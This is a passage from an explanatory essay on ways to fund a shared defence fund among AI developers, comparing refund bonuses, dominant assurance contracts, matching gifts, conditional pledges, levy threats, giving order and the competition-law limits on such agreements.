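Each firm does better by accepting, whatever the others do, so it no longer has to trust them to accept. All five should accept, and the organiser should never have to pay the bonus. Cason and colleagues compare this to deposit insurance, which prevents bank runs and so, in theory, never has to pay out. If one firm did refuse, the bonuses would cost $2 million, a risk that a foundation or a government could easily afford.

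The organiser could make a profit by charging each firm almost $12 million. Tabarrok expects competition between organisers to push the price down towards cost. He presents the idea in *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) as a challenge to Samuelson's conclusion that no decentralised pricing system can provide the best level of a public good.

Laboratory experiments suggest that bonuses help campaigns succeed. In the experiment with groups of ten, Cason and colleagues offered some groups a 20% bonus on pledges made in the first half of the campaign. The success rate was more than 50% higher than in campaigns without bonuses. Participants kept pledging in the second half, when they could no longer earn a bonus. Offering the bonus throughout also raised the success rate, but it led to a last-minute rush, and some campaigns just missed their targets,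 so the organiser had to pay the bonuses. A 10% bonus worked less well. An earlier experiment, *Donation based crowdfunding with refund bonuses* (2019), found that bonuses also helped when people could choose among several projects.

These participants knew exactly what each project was worth to them, and the organisers knew that every project was worth funding. Cason and Zubrickas (2017) show in *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* that, in theory, a project is certain to be funded if the total bonus on offer does not exceed the good's net value, which is $20 million for the repair centre. An organiser who overestimates a project's value may have to pay bonuses when it fails to get funded.

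Tabarrok's calculations show how much private information can matter. Suppose each participant's benefit is equally likely to be anything from zero to some maximum, and only the participant knows it. If the group is large, an organiser who wants the highest profit will require about half the group to accept, and the campaign will succeed only about half the time. When it succeeds, those who refused still benefit without paying.

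*Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that such contracts are unlikely to raise much money in realistic conditions, because it's hard to identify many people who value a good above some minimum. This is less of a problem with five developers than with a million households, because an organiser could study five firms closely. Each firm would still have a reason to understate what defence is worth to it.

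### Matching each other's gifts

Matching makes defence cheaper for each giver. Joel Guttman proposed in 1978 that contributors first announce the rates at which they will match one another's gifts, then decide what to give. Varian (1990), in *Sequential Provision of Public Goods*, analysed a similar arrangement between two contributors.

Suppose that two developers each receive 1% of the benefit in the earlier example, where society has $10 billion at stake. Without matching, they stop at a combined total of $100 million, perhaps $50 million each. If each offers to add a dollar for every dollar the other gives, a dollar of defence costs each developer only 50 cents, so they keep giving until the total reaches $200 million, or $100 million each. The extra defence is worth about $69 million to each developer and costs it $50 million, so each is about $19 million better off.

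Varian proved that when two contributors each choose the rate at which they match the other's gifts, the only equilibrium provides the efficient amount of the public good. No planner is needed, because each contributor benefits from the other's gifts and so has a reason to make them cheaper.

The theorem assumes that no firm can opt out, which matters if the firms are unequal. Suppose one firm receives 2% of the benefit and the other 1%. Without matching, the larger firm pays $200 million and the smaller one pays nothing. With matching, the total rises to $300 million, but the smaller firm pays $100 million for extra defence worth about $41 million to it, so it would rather not take part.

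Matching, like any agreement among developers alone, leaves out the benefit to everyone else, so the two equal firms contribute only 2% of the efficient $10 billion. The same limit applies to a target or a refund bonus if only developers take part.

A government can match gifts. In this example, a firm with 2% of the benefit gives $200 million with or without a dollar-for-dollar match, so the match raises the total to $400 million. If the government instead spent $200 million of its own without matching, it would crowd out the firm's entire gift and the total would stay at $200 million. To reach $10 billion through matching, the government would have to pay 98 cents of every dollar.

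### Pledges that depend on rivals

A developer could also promise to give only if its rivals do. In the original five-firm example, each firm gives $2.17 million, although all five would be better off if each gave $10 million. If each signed a pledge to give $10 million on condition that the other four did the same, the agreement would be as good for each firm as having another $8.8 million to spend on itself.

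If one of the five firms refuses to sign, the pledges lapse and every firm goes back to giving $2.17 million. That should persuade the fifth firm to sign, but only if it believes the others will let the agreement lapse. The other four would still gain the equivalent of $6.2 million each by going ahead without the fifth. The fifth would then gain the equivalent of nearly $18 million, about twice what it would get by signing, so it has good reason to wait and see whether the others go ahead.

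A looser condition, such as "if at least three others give", makes the agreement easier to start but allows the last firm to benefit without giving. A strict condition makes every firm essential, so any one of them can block the agreement. The best choice depends on whether the organiser is more worried about one free-rider or about having no fund at all.

Many people seem to want this kind of arrangement, and the equal shares in technology funds suggest some companies do too. Cason and colleagues cite a reanalysis of laboratory games in which 62% of contributors were conditional cooperators. A conditional pledge lets such people commit without the risk of giving alone.

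Credits would make these pledges hard to enforce. A developer that spends 40 cents to supply a dollar of credits can meet a $10 million pledge for $4 million, while a rival that gives cash pays the full amount. The firms would need either to agree on how to value credits or to count only cash.

### The threat of a levy

A government can make every firm's gift essential by threatening them all with a levy. Suppose it announces that it will charge five developers $20 million each unless they together put $75 million into a defence fund by the end of the year. If each gives $15 million, each saves $5 million. If one gives nothing while the others give $15 million each, the total is only $60 million and that firm has to pay the levy.

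A threatened levy works like a funding target, but if the fund fails, firms face a penalty instead of getting a refund. If the levy ignores earlier gifts, a firm that gave $15 million before the fund failed pays $35 million altogether. Firms will then delay giving if they doubt that their rivals will give. The government could avoid this by returning the gifts or deducting them from the levy.

British gambling provides the best evidence that the threat of a levy can increase voluntary donations. The largest operators gave more than they had pledged while a levy was threatened, but donations fell sharply in the year before the levy began. A threat therefore has to be believable, but it must not seem certain to be carried out.

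The threat of the charge also gives the five developers no reason to give more than $75 million, even if the efficient amount is much higher.

### Whether it helps to give first

In theory, donations can total less when one donor decides first, although fundraisers like to start with a large gift. Suppose two developers consider only profit, and the larger would pay $200 million for defence if it were alone, while the smaller would pay $150 million. If they decide at the same time, the larger pays $200 million and the smaller pays nothing. If the larger instead decides first, publicly and irrevocably, it gives nothing, because the smaller will then pay $150 million. The larger loses defence worth about $58 million to it but saves $200 million, and the total falls by a quarter.

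Varian showed that this happens when the two firms want fairly similar amounts. If the smaller firm would have paid less than about $74 million, the larger would rather pay the whole amount itself. If the smaller firm goes first, it gives nothing and the larger still pays $200 million, so the order does no harm. An organiser who wants the larger total should therefore let the firm with less at stake commit first. Varian also found that this firm would pay more than the larger one for the right to go first, because it would be free-riding on a more generous firm.

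Evidence from actual fundraising suggests the opposite. Cason and colleagues cite a 2002 field experiment by John List and David Lucking-Reiley, in which a charity attracted more donors and larger gifts when it started with more seed money. In their own experiment, Cason and colleagues found that the amount pledged by the halfway point was an important predictor of success.

The two findings describe different situations. Varian's first mover uses its position to commit to giving little, whereas the charity's donors saw that someone had already given a lot. Cason and colleagues argue that early pledges matter because people treat them as a sign that others will cooperate. In their theory, the timing of gifts in a campaign with refunds shouldn't matter to people who care only about their payoffs, but it did matter.

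A large first gift from one developer should help a defence fund if the other developers are conditional cooperators, but it may hurt if they care only about profit, because they can see that someone else has already paid. An organiser could reduce that risk by making the first gift conditional. For example, a developer might offer $20 million towards a $40 million centre on condition that others match it. Its rivals would see its commitment, but they wouldn't get the centre unless they paid the rest.

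### What competition law allows

Matching, conditional pledges and common fees all require rivals to agree on what each will do. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union has a similar rule. Agreements between competitors on prices or output are the most likely to break these rules.

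An agreement that five developers will each give $10 million in cash to an independent foundation doesn't by itself fix prices. The companies that paid equal shares into the 2014 open-source fund did so publicly. The risk of price-fixing grows if the firms also agree to recover the money from customers, for example through a 1% surcharge on model use, because that would be an agreement on prices regardless of what the money was for.

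Credits are harder to coordinate than cash because they are discounts on the products the developers compete to sell. If developers agreed to offer hospitals no more than 50% off, a hospital that might have bargained for 70% would be worse off. Nearly all the defence funding pledged in 2026 is in credits, so the law's tightest limits on agreement apply to most of what developers currently give.

An agreement with a charitable purpose can still break antitrust law. Eight Ivy League universities and MIT used to agree on how much financial aid to offer students admitted to more than one of them. The US Justice Department sued in 1991, and MIT fought the case. In 1993 an appeals court held that antitrust law applied to the aid, but that the trial court had to weigh the agreement's social benefits as well as its effect on competition. Developers that agreed on discounts for hospitals could face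 a similar examination.

Meetings held for a good cause can also lead to harmful agreements. In 2011 the European Commission fined Procter & Gamble and Unilever about €315 million for fixing laundry powder prices. The cartel had grown out of an industry programme to reduce the environmental impact of detergents.

Developers can lower the risk by letting an independent foundation propose and collect the contributions. If contributions depend on revenue, an outside accountant can calculate each firm's share without showing the figures to its rivals. Each firm should also remain free to give more and to set its own prices. A levy avoids most of these difficulties because the firms are obeying a law and don't need to agree with one another.
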